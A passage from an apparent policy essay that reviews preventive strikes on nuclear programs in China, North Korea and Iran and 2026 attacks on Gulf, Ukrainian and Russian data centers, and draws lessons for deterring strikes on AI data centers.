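Mao Zedong authorized a full-scale nuclear program in January 1955. By the early 1960s the United States was photographing China's main nuclear plants from satellites and U-2 spy planes flown by Taiwanese pilots. President John F. Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, quote an adviser's recollection of Kennedy wondering aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to take out the Chinese facilities, since "they've only got a couple".

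In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a long list of ways to coerce China into accepting a ban on nuclear tests. The list included sabotage, a naval blockade, conventional air attacks on the nuclear plants and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The covering memo called overt force unrealistic, but said that China might give in quickly instead of escalating if the Soviet Union cooperated.

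In July 1963 Kennedy therefore told his envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said that having the bomb would make China more restrained, because the countries without one shouted the loudest. He was also in no position to plot with Washington against another communist state, however bad his relations with Mao were.

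The next possible partner was Taiwan. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its president, came to Washington and proposed commando raids on the nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He had approved the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba two years earlier and did not want another operation "based more on hope than on realistic appraisals". The two governments nevertheless set up a group to study the idea.

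By December the Joint Chiefs also had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested looking at nuclear weapons instead. Israel later destroyed Osirak with only eight bombers. China's plants were exposed in that American planes could reach them, but they were deep inside a huge country, and destroying them would have looked a lot like the start of a war.

### Four or five years at best

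After Kennedy's assassination, the most careful study of an attack came from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner who consulted the CIA and the Pentagon. In *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964), he concluded that bombing would put the plants out of operation for perhaps four or five years at best. China's scientists and research laboratories would survive, and aerial photographs could not show where the laboratories were. Once China had rebuilt, the United States would have to decide whether to attack again "under less favorable circumstances".

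A commando raid would be easier to deny but would do less damage. A hundred men might overwhelm the guards at one plant and wreck some key equipment before being killed. The other plants would then tighten their security, so the raids would have to be simultaneous. The Chinese might also make superficial repairs, leaving American analysts unable to tell from photographs whether a reactor still worked. The United States would then not know whether it had delayed the program by four months or four years.

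Robert Johnson also saw a timing problem. An early attack made more military sense, because the United States could not count on destroying all of China's weapons once it had a stockpile. Other countries would also start to accept China as a nuclear power after its first test. But hardly anyone would accept an attack as justified before China had done anything aggressive. Threatening one in advance would only prompt the Chinese to build air defenses around the plants.

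Robert Johnson's greatest doubt was whether the United States had found all the important sites, and American intelligence was more mistaken than he knew. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' first bombs had, and thought they had found the reactor making it at Baotou. In the fall of 1963 a Taiwanese pilot tried and failed to fly an infrared camera over the site to learn whether the reactor was already running and so too dangerous to bomb. By Burr and Richelson's account, Baotou had no plutonium reactor. The bomb's fuel was enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson believed was unfinished and might never be finished. The plant had produced its first satisfactory weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, three months before he completed his study.

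A bombing campaign would probably have included Lanzhou, because it was on the list of known sites. But a commando raid on Baotou, the one target Robert Johnson thought a sabotage team might destroy, would have missed Lanzhou, where China was making the fuel for its bomb. The strike model's *s*, the chance that an attack stops the project, would have been very low for that raid even if it had destroyed its target.

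The same mistake made the forecasts wrong. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nur, in the western desert, and the analysts recognized a test site that could be ready within two months. They still predicted no test until after the end of the year, because they thought Baotou could not have made enough plutonium by then. On October 15, the day before China exploded its first bomb, the CIA changed the forecast to a test within six to eight months.

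### Deciding to live with it

A month earlier, on September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's secretaries of state and defense, CIA director and national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack alone. They would consider bombing China's nuclear plants only if war with China broke out for some other reason. Johnson approved this the same day, along with one more approach to Moscow. When Bundy raised the subject over lunch ten days later, the Soviet ambassador replied that his government already took a Chinese bomb for granted.

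By 1964, the American officials considering a strike all expected China to get the bomb soon. In the strike model, *p* was close to 1, and at that level a government should attack unless attacking would do more harm than it could hope to prevent. The officials disagreed mainly about how large the preventable harm, *L*, was.

Robert Johnson thought a nuclear China would remain cautious, since the United States could devastate China, which could do very little to the United States. The dispute continued into September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, still wanted a limited air attack and said that over 15 years the consequences of a Chinese bomb would be "horrendous". Walt Rostow of the State Department answered that nuclear weapons make countries cautious, and that the Soviets had advanced less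 after getting them than before.

The best criticism of Robert Johnson's study came after the test, in Rathjens (1964), *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, written for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Rathjens objected that relative strength is the wrong measure in the nuclear age, because a weak country needs only a few weapons to do unacceptable damage to a strong one, and because Americans might mind losing their two or three largest cities more than China's leaders would mind losing theirs. Rathjens also thought the study didn't consider how an attack would affect other countries thinking of building a bomb.

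Later events favor Robert Johnson on the first point. Getting the bomb did not lead China to launch an onslaught against its neighbors, and within a decade it was on much better terms with Washington, which is hard to imagine if American bombers had hit Lanzhou. Burr and Richelson think an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. But restraint did have a downside. Rowen had warned that China might give nuclear technology to others, and it later helped Pakistan build its bomb.

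Fear of retaliation also mattered. China could not reach American territory, so the most likely target was Taiwan. If China attacked the island, the United States would have to either hit back and risk a much larger war or leave an ally to face the attack alone. Taiwan's own government worried less about this than Washington did. After the test, its president, Chiang Kai-shek, demanded an attack on China's nuclear plants because he expected to be the bomb's first target.

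President Johnson also wanted to avoid a fight with China because he was running for election as the candidate of peace and trying to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. No one can say how much the election influenced him, but his caution was probably more than a campaign tactic, since he still took care not to provoke China when he escalated in Vietnam the year after the election.

### The fuel rods at Yongbyon

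North Korea's nuclear center at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, began with a small research reactor from the Soviet Union. In 1980, photographs showed parts for what looked like a larger reactor beside a big hole, according to Brookings (2016). By 1994 that discovery had led to a crisis. That spring, North Korea shut down its reactor and began removing the spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for five or six bombs, according to Sigal's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*. International inspectors had not been able to determine how much plutonium the country had already extracted.

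William Perry, President Bill Clinton's secretary of defense, had a plan to destroy the Yongbyon site with cruise missiles and F-117 stealth fighters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017), he believed the attack could destroy the plant without spreading radiation. If he was right, the attack would have done little direct harm, and in that respect Yongbyon was an easier target than China's plants had been.

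Israel had hurried to bomb the Osirak reactor before it started up and became too dangerous to hit. The Yongbyon reactor had already run, and the deadline there was the extraction of plutonium from its fuel rods. As long as the plutonium stayed in the rods, everyone knew where it was. *The Crisis Last Time*, a later article by Perry and his former Pentagon colleague Ash Carter, explains that extracted plutonium could go anywhere and would be much harder to find and destroy. A finished AI model creates the same kind of deadline, since its owner can copy the weights to another site.

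A strike may already have been too late to destroy some of the plutonium. According to the Heritage Foundation's *North Korea's Nuclear Threat Challenges the World and Tests America's Resolve*, published that year, South Korean officials believed that the North had enough for one to three weapons, and others thought it had already built one or two. But the paper also forecast that a larger reactor at Yongbyon, perhaps ready within a year, would yield enough plutonium for about six bombs annually. On these estimates, an attack might have left North Korea with up to three bombs but could have kept it from making several more every year. Doubts about intelligence were therefore a much weaker reason for restraint than they had been in 1964.

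### Seoul as the hostage

Perry held back because he was sure that North Korea would answer a strike with a conventional attack on South Korea, and he thought the fighting could easily spread. The North had an army of a million men and hundreds of guns hidden along the border, and it had threatened to turn Seoul into a "lake of fire".

The Week's *Pentagon documents reveal how America once planned for a nuclear war* reports a Pentagon estimate of 52,000 American military casualties in the first three months of a full war. The Washington Examiner's *History lesson* gives a planners' estimate of up to a million military and civilian casualties on both sides. Perry never doubted that the United States and South Korea would win.

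These were forecasts, and similar ones have been wrong. In 2007, for example, the CIA wrongly expected Syria to go to war over its reactor. North Korea might also have accepted the loss without retaliating, since its leaders cared above all about surviving and a war would have destroyed them. But its guns were already in place and could have done enormous harm within hours of an order, so a government could fear the result without being certain that North Korea would fire them.

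The exposed reactor at Yongbyon made an attack tempting, but North Korea's ability to shell Seoul made it frightening. As with Taiwan in 1964, the most likely victim of retaliation was an American ally. Supporters of agreed exposure hope that a data center can be both a target worth hitting and a hostage for its owner's good behavior. At Yongbyon, the reactor's vulnerability did nothing to protect it. Perry's plan would have been much harder to turn down if North Korea's artillery had been out of range of Seoul.

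### A bargain on television

The crisis ended when former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June. Clinton was hesitant about the trip but, as Carpenter recounts in the National Interest, eventually told Carter that he had no objection, provided that Carter passed on a list of American demands. Carter then announced the outline of a deal on CNN. Clinton could hardly order an air strike after a peace offer on live television, and he accepted the deal. Under the resulting Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its work at Yongbyon in return for help with energy.

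Preventing the attack may have required both Seoul and Carter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a North Korean arsenal would be a loss of 100 to the United States and is 90 percent likely if nobody acts. An attack brings a direct loss of 2 and works 80 percent of the time, and the war that might follow adds an expected loss of 40. A bargain brings a loss of 5 and halves the chance of an arsenal.

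| | Expected loss with Seoul exposed | Expected loss if North Korea could not hit back |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 90 | 90 |
| Attack | 60 | 20 |
| Bargain | 50 | 50 |

The United States holds back only when Seoul is exposed and a bargain is on offer. Without the bargain, attacking is still better than doing nothing, and without the threat to Seoul, attacking is better than bargaining. If the expected cost of war were above 70, the threat to Seoul would be enough by itself to prevent an attack, and Perry's account suggests he may have seen it that way. Clinton, too, later gave a "sobering estimate" as one reason for not approving air strikes.

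Washington had no such bargain with China in 1964. It had hoped to make one with Moscow at China's expense, and when that failed, it relied on its judgment that a Chinese bomb was tolerable. The Clinton administration did not consider a North Korean bomb tolerable, so it needed an outcome it could accept without attacking.

The deal lasted eight years, until 2002, when it collapsed amid evidence that North Korea was cheating. Robert Johnson had expected bombing China to gain only four or five years, but the two programs were too different for the comparison to prove much. North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons, so although waiting had avoided a war in 1994, it had also made any later attack far more dangerous. When a strike was considered again in 2017, Perry still advised against one for the time being, but he now feared that the regime might use those weapons in desperation if it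 was losing.

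## Iran's nuclear sites, from Stuxnet to the 2026 war

The United States held back from attacking China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994, but it attacked Iran. Over about seventeen years, the United States and Israel between them used nearly every rung of the escalation ladder that MAIM's supporters describe, from a computer worm in 2009 to a war that began in February 2026 and had not ended by December. For most of that time the main targets belonged to one program, so we can trace how Iran responded at each stage and whether the milder attacks made the harsher ones unnecessary.

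Iran's nuclear program, which Iran has always called peaceful, centers on enriching uranium. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate U-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need less than 5 percent U-235, and bombs generally use about 90 percent. Iran built its main enrichment plant at Natanz and a smaller one inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. It processed uranium at Isfahan and stored some in tunnels there.

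### A worm in the centrifuges

The Stuxnet worm took over the equipment that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz and made them spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. Hardly anyone doubts that the American and Israeli governments made it, though neither has admitted it.

In November 2009 Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed, more than ever before. Three months later Iran had taken about 1,000 of them out of use, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred that the machines had broken and that the Stuxnet worm could have caused this.

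Early estimates put the delay Stuxnet caused Iran at three to five years, and later ones at months. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's monthly output of enriched uranium rose from 80 to 120 kilograms. Albright's institute still called the effect significant in a later report quoted by the Iran Times. Iran shut down many of its cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, for months, and the Natanz plant grew more slowly. But hundreds of replacement centrifuges arrived despite international sanctions, according to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011).

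Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, thinks even this overstates the worm's effect. She calls the evidence circumstantial and suggests that the attack may on balance have helped Iran. USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* estimates that about 10 percent of the centrifuges failed each year anyway. At that rate, a plant the size of Natanz would lose nearly 900 in an ordinary year. Stuxnet is still the most likely explanation for the loss of 1,000 within a few months, but the damage amounted to roughly one extra year of normal failures.

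Stuxnet resembles the covert cyberattack in the strike model, except that Iran probably retaliated, though mildly. American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with flooding American banks' websites with traffic between 2011 and 2013.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay concludes from Stuxnet that cyberattacks appeal most when deterrence is intact. A government that wants to avoid open war looks for an attack it can deny. If this is right, years of sabotage are not evidence that an attacker will keep to sabotage once it stops fearing retaliation.

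### Sabotage sends the work underground

In July 2020 a fire, probably sabotage, broke out in a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, Iran's nuclear chief announced that Iran would build a larger hall "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz". Digging began that year at a site now known as Pickaxe Mountain.

A blackout hit Natanz the following April. Power is easy to restore, but centrifuges have to slow down gradually, and suddenly losing both main and backup power can wreck them. Zetter reports in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that David Albright therefore believed the saboteurs were targeting the centrifuges. Within days Iran announced it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, a level that takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

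Assassins killed several scientists connected with the program between 2010 and 2012. Another assassination, in November 2020, killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work. Iran blamed Israel, and days after the killing its parliament passed a law ordering more enrichment and less cooperation with inspectors. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying an agreement that had given inspectors wider access, and it closed its centrifuge workshops to them.

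Iran might have done much of this anyway, because the United States had abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal three years earlier and brought back sanctions. The move into the mountain is easier to attribute to sabotage, since Iran announced the new site as the replacement for the hall that burned. What happened at Natanz fits Barnett and Scher's worry that each side in an AI standoff will repair whatever weakness the last attack exploited.

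### The zone of immunity

Fordow had made Israel fear a move underground long before 2020. In November 2011 Ehud Barak, then defense minister, said that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity". The Council on Foreign Relations quotes him as saying that beyond this point Israel "might not be technically capable of launching a surgical operation". Barak accepted that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not ordered a bomb, but he worried that Iran would first make its program safe from attack and later decide whether to build one.

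He thought there were probably nine months left in which anyone could do anything practical about Iran's nuclear program, according to the Washington Institute. He told a parliamentary committee that Iran could then finish the program "at its convenience", Israel National News reported. Israel would also have to rely on other countries to deal with the threat. The United States could wait longer because it had much heavier bombs.

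In the strike model, reliable warning is no longer a good reason to wait once the rival is about to move into a bunker. Barak was describing that situation, in which Israel might have to attack before Iran had decided to build a bomb, only because it could not attack later.

Fordow is the best historical argument for agreed exposure. If the plant had been in the open, and Israel had been sure it would stay there, Barak could have waited to see whether Khamenei ordered a nuclear weapon built.

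But by November 2012 Barak had moved his deadline to "next spring or early summer" (The Jewish Press, 2012), and Israel did not attack until 2025. He also had reasons to make the danger sound urgent. By his own account, published by Tablet, Israel's leaders had agreed to strike only if everything else had failed, they had international and above all American backing, and they could show a compelling need to act at that moment. The approaching zone of immunity was meant to meet the last condition. A claimed deadline can therefore be partly an attempt to persuade an ally.

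Barak also feared that Iran would spread its program over more sites, and he talked about this as much as about burial. Dispersal is gradual, but it still made him feel that time was running out, even though he could not name a date. His reaction weakens an earlier point in favor of Mazarr's milder measures, that spare capacity creates no deadline because it has no completion date. An agreement that banned bunkers but allowed unlimited dispersal might leave a nervous rival feeling much as Barak did.

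Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium at Fordow for 15 years and to let inspectors check. This left less reason to bomb the site, even though the mountain still protected it as well as before. While the arrangement lasted, it served the purpose of agreed exposure without requiring Iran to leave itself open to attack. Iran started enriching there again in 2019, after the United States had left the deal.

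### Twelve days in June 2025

By early 2025 Israel had a different kind of opportunity. *This is a window of opportunity for an attack on Iran* (Limor, 2025) listed the weakening of Iran's allies, the damage Israel had already done to Iran's air defenses, Donald Trump's return to office and Iran's progress toward a bomb. Only the last concerned the nuclear program. The others meant that an attack would be easier and retaliation weaker.

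Trump opened talks with Iran that spring, but his government came to demand that Iran give up enrichment completely, and Iran refused. On June 12 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Monash Lens' *Israel’s attack on Iran* (2025) describes this finding as legal cover for an attack, and lists clear summer nights among the practical reasons for the timing. Also on June 12, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on June 13, but Israel started bombing that day and they never went.

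Israel attacked days before the next round of American-Iranian talks. It soon controlled Iran's skies, killed senior generals and nuclear scientists, and hit Natanz and Fordow, according to Brookings (2025). But it had no bomb that could destroy Fordow. New Lines Magazine's *The Fordow Conundrum* (2025) described Israel's strategy as destroying as much as possible alone and then offering the United States the chance to destroy the rest, which lowered the threshold for American intervention.

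On June 22 the United States joined the attack. Fordow was reportedly at least 80 meters underground, and the heaviest American conventional bomb penetrates about 60 meters. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) explains that the bombers aimed at a ventilation shaft and dropped a second bomb into the hole made by the first. They used twelve bombs at Fordow, and cruise missiles closed the tunnel entrances at Isfahan. Fordow had probably been in the zone of immunity by Israel's standards for years, but the Americans had studied the site for more than 15 years and had found a way to attack it.

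Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the war. It retaliated against the United States only once, attacking an American base in Qatar on June 23. It announced the attack in advance, and nobody was killed. A ceasefire followed the next day. Iranian officials counted more than 1,000 dead in Iran, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

The bombing did far more damage than Stuxnet. An assessment quoted in Kurdistan24's *After U.S. Strikes, Iran Increases Work at Mysterious Underground Site* mentions nearly 22,000 centrifuges and finds that Iran's enrichment plants no longer gave it an identifiable route to weapons-grade uranium. Estimates of the delay ranged from a few months, in a leaked intelligence assessment, to the Pentagon's one to two years and Trump's claim of decades (Croucher, 2026, *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*). The question remains unsettled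 because nobody from outside Iran has been allowed in to look.

### Uranium without inspectors

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began. By the agency's usual yardstick, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran kept at least some of its most highly enriched uranium in the tunnels at Isfahan. The cruise missiles hit the tunnel entrances and may well have left the contents intact. In February 2026, satellite images showed vehicles regularly coming and going at the tunnel entrance.

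The IAEA aims to notice within a month if enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb goes missing. It has not been able to check Iran's stockpile since June 2025, when it withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On July 2, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Inspections partly resumed. Iran let inspectors back into the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August 2025, and in September it agreed on a procedure that would cover every declared site. It canceled that agreement in November, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution pressing it for information. By February 2026, inspectors had visited every site that the bombs had missed except one early-stage construction project, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They had visited none of the sites that were hit. Iran wrote that month that normal inspections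 were impossible while threats against it continued.

The second war ended most of the remaining inspections. Inspectors visited Bushehr in June 2026, but the European Union noted in September that they had carried out no inspections since the previous report. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that in November inspectors still did not know where the new Isfahan plant was.

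The June 2025 strikes therefore destroyed most of Iran's known centrifuges but left it unclear what remained. In the strike model, a government has much less reason to wait when it cannot count on a warning. A limited attack that drives out the inspectors makes the next attack look more reasonable, even if the target has done nothing new.

Inspectors' knowledge was far from complete before the bombing. They had not been inside Iran's centrifuge workshops since 2021, and the IAEA's board had just found that the agency could not rule out a diversion of nuclear material. Still, the inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 percent.

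### The war that began in February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on February 17 and 26, 2026, and technical talks were due to start in Vienna the following week. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28, between rounds of negotiation, as in 2025. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in December that "it was the Americans who bombed the negotiating table," as quoted in ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

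The opening strikes killed Khamenei and many other senior officials. By the eighteenth day the United States and Israel had hit more than 7,800 targets, according to American military figures reported by WHMI, a Michigan radio station. Few of these targets were nuclear. The IAEA found damage to entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant, and a wrecked structure about 350 meters from the reactor at Bushehr. Stricker (2026) adds a uranium ore processing plant to this list. Reuters (2026) found that the IAEA's June report had changed very little from the one it issued on the eve of the war.

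Iran's response was also much broader than it had been in 2025.

| | June 2025 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 days | More than nine months, with truces |
| What the attackers hit | Nuclear sites, air defenses, commanders and scientists | The national leadership and thousands of other targets, few of them nuclear |
| Iran's reply | Missiles at Israel and one announced attack on an American base | Attacks on several countries in the region, American sites, shipping and Gulf data centers |
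| How the fighting stopped | Ceasefire the day after Iran hit the base | A memorandum in June and another truce in August, but strikes continued |

Iran also used its position on the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. Its attacks on ships pushed up oil prices ahead of the American midterm elections, Holland and Alashray reported in July (*Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026). Gulf governments lost faith in American protection, according to The Irish Times (*More trouble in the Strait*, 2026). By early December talks were stalled, the United States was blockading Iran's ports, and British maritime authorities were recording attacks on tankers almost daily.

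Iran had reason to give only a token reply to the United States in 2025, because the American attack was limited to three sites and a bigger response would have put Iran's government at risk. In 2026 the attackers killed Iran's leader at the start, so Iran had much less to gain from restraint. Its surviving leaders may also have decided that their mild reply in 2025 had encouraged the second attack. Both explanations fit the evidence, and both suggest that anyone planning a limited strike on a data center needs to make the victim believe that restraint will protect what it has left.

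### Did the first war cause the second?

The June 2025 strikes made another attack easier. Israel had neutralized Iran's air defenses, and the United States had bombed Iran and suffered almost no harm in return. American leaders could reasonably have concluded that the next attack would also bring little harm. In the strike model, if the attacker sees a mild response and then expects a loss of 1 from wider retaliation instead of 10, the threshold for attacking exposed sites drops from 0.275 to about 0.16. The outcome in 2026 suggests that Washington underestimated Iran's likely response, whereas the CIA had overestimated Syria's in 2007.

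The strikes also left the uranium unaccounted for and removed the people who might have found it. Barak, who had left politics by then, said during the 2025 war that Israel could not significantly delay the program alone and that only full-scale war or a new deal could stop it (Arab News, *Only full-scale war or new deal can stop Iran’s nuclear program*, 2025). No deal followed, and full-scale war began eight months later.

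But the choice of targets suggests that the nuclear program was only one reason for the second war, and perhaps not the main one. A government concerned mainly with enrichment would not need to hit thousands of other targets and kill the head of state. Protests had broken out in Iran on December 28, and an American or Israeli attack had seemed likely for weeks. Some conditions that favored war, including the weakness of Iran's allies, existed before June 2025.

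Pickaxe Mountain is the best evidence against the idea that the first strikes caused the second war mainly by driving Iran's nuclear program underground. If they had, the mountain should have been near the top of the target list. The Jerusalem Post reported that satellite images from February 10 showed Iran hurrying to protect the site, yet *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) notes that the United States did not strike it in either campaign. The site may have been too hard to destroy, but an attacker driven by the fear of losing its last chance would probably still have hit the entrances, as the United States did at Isfahan.

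The first war probably made the second more likely by making it look less risky and leaving behind an alarming uncertainty, but it probably would not have led to war on that scale without the other causes. Escalation between China and the United States would also be different, because neither nuclear power could bomb the other for weeks and expect to escape nuclear retaliation. This makes a deliberate second round less likely after a strike on a data center, but it also makes a misjudgment about the first round far more dangerous.

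### The most exposed site and the least

Natanz suffered the worm, the fire, the blackout and two bombing campaigns. Its main halls were underground but much shallower than Fordow's, and some of its workshops were above ground. Fordow had no known attack on that scale until June 2025, and Pickaxe Mountain had none by early November 2026. The comparison is not a fair test, since Natanz was also the oldest and most important of the three. But it does show that leaving a site open to attack does not make its enemies wait, since they attacked Natanz repeatedly even though they could have struck it later.

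Supporters of agreed exposure could answer that Natanz was never a hostage in their sense, because no agreement left it exposed and Iran could not threaten comparable damage to Israel's or America's nuclear programs. That is true, and it limits what we can learn from the case about two evenly matched rivals. The case is more relevant to a country that is far behind in AI and has only a few data centers to put at risk.

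Pickaxe Mountain has meanwhile revived the zone of immunity. Israeli intelligence believes that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into it in the fall of 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). CSIS could neither confirm nor rule this out. It recorded more traffic at the site in 2026 than in any earlier year, but doubted that the site was ready for enrichment. Iran had promised in the June memorandum to keep its nuclear program as it was, but construction continued. Iran could argue that construction already under way was part of the status quo, so an agreement against hardening data centers would need a rule for half-built bunkers.

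Trump told an interviewer in early November that attacking the mountain was no "big deal" and would take an hour. Croucher argues that the mountain's granite protects Iran less than the uncertainty about what would survive an attack. CSIS thinks bombing Iran every few months is unsustainable and sees a verified agreement as the only lasting solution. An agreement in 2020 to rebuild the centrifuge hall above ground might have prevented this new deadline, but Iran had just lost the old hall because saboteurs could reach it.

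## Data centers hit in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine in 2026

Until 2026 the debate about exposed data centers relied on comparisons with bombers, reactors and centrifuges. On March 1, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In the fall, Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's data centers. These attacks show how little it takes to disable a data center and how its owners react. They can't show whether agreed exposure would keep the peace, because none of these governments had agreed to leave anything exposed and all of them were already fighting.

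### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Drones directly hit two of the Amazon buildings, both in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a drone struck close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it. According to Amazon, quoted in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026), the attacks damaged the structures and disrupted the power supply, and in some cases firefighting caused water damage.

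Iran was retaliating against Gulf states that host American forces. Its state media said the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain data center because it supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). That may have been part of the reason, but in the same month the Guards also named Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia as legitimate targets, which suggests that a company's nationality mattered at least as much as what any one data center was used for.

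Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", separate groups of data centers, so that a failure in one leaves the others running. This works well against fires and power cuts, which rarely affect several zones at once, but an enemy can choose to hit all of them. In April the war knocked out a second zone in Bahrain, and Amazon's whole Bahrain region went offline.

On September 15 Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Amazon said it had "exhausted every option" in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Most customers had already moved to other regions using backups or data they could still reach. The company was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised an update on them in the coming months. The next update for customers in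 Bahrain was due in early 2027.

So the drones permanently destroyed only what had no copy elsewhere, and the same would have been true of a model's weights.

The strikes probably exposed Iran to very little extra punishment, since the United States and Israel were already bombing it heavily. Iran also had far less computing infrastructure to lose. In the strike model, both the direct cost and the expected loss from retaliation in kind were close to zero.

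### Stargate UAE and the October threats

A much larger target was under construction near Abu Dhabi, where the UAE and several American companies were planning a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering ten square miles. Its first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, was due to begin operating in 2026. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map that purportedly showed the site. The location was not public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that it was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Putting the campus close to a military base had made it more likely to come under fire.

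By September the UAE was rethinking the campus, according to six people quoted in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It would probably build a network of data centers around the country instead of one enormous site. Officials were considering putting some of them underground, and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. They also planned interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. The first phase would go ahead with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said only that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

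The UAE's plans resemble what Iraq and Iran did after attacks on their nuclear sites, though the UAE was reacting to strikes on someone else's buildings. The plans also show a problem with agreed exposure that its supporters have hardly discussed. The UAE wants protection from Iran, which is not competing to build superintelligence, but a bunker that keeps out Iranian drones would also make it harder for China to stop an American company from training a dangerous model there. If Washington and Beijing promised not to harden their data centers, either could cite a hostile third country with cheap drones as a good reason to break the promise, and might well be sincere.

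In October Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" could come under attack if intense fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Two Iranian security officials later told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans for attacking undersea cables and would try to prevent repairs. Less than 1 percent of international bandwidth passes through the Strait of Hormuz, so cutting the cables there would hurt the Gulf much more than the rest of the world.

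Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks Iran made these threats to deter another American campaign. He says in The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026) that Tehran wants Gulf governments and company executives to worry about their investments and pressure President Trump. This makes the data centers hostages in Schelling's sense, although Iran offers none of its own in exchange. As with Seoul in 1994, the threat is against an American ally rather than the United States itself.

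Iran had already weakened its threat by carrying out part of it. Amazon's Bahrain region was beyond saving by September, so threatening it could no longer restrain anyone. Stargate UAE is a better hostage because most of its value is still to come, but the more the UAE disperses and buries the project, the less Iran can threaten. Peace talks were stalled in early December, and nobody could yet say whether Iran's warning had restrained Washington.

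### Russia and Ukraine trade strikes

Russia began hitting Ukrainian data centers on September 23. By October 8 it had damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, some of them more than once. The Russian defense ministry said the sites processed intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes two of the early attacks, both on office buildings in Kyiv. Ukraine then struck Yandex, which provides Russians with search, taxis, maps and cloud computing, and after that Sberbank, the country's largest bank.

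| Date | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| September 25 | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damaged, but services continued from backup sites |
| September 26 | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shut down, interrupting several television channels |
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Halted completely |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga region | Several modules disabled |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Halted completely |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Unfinished building damaged |

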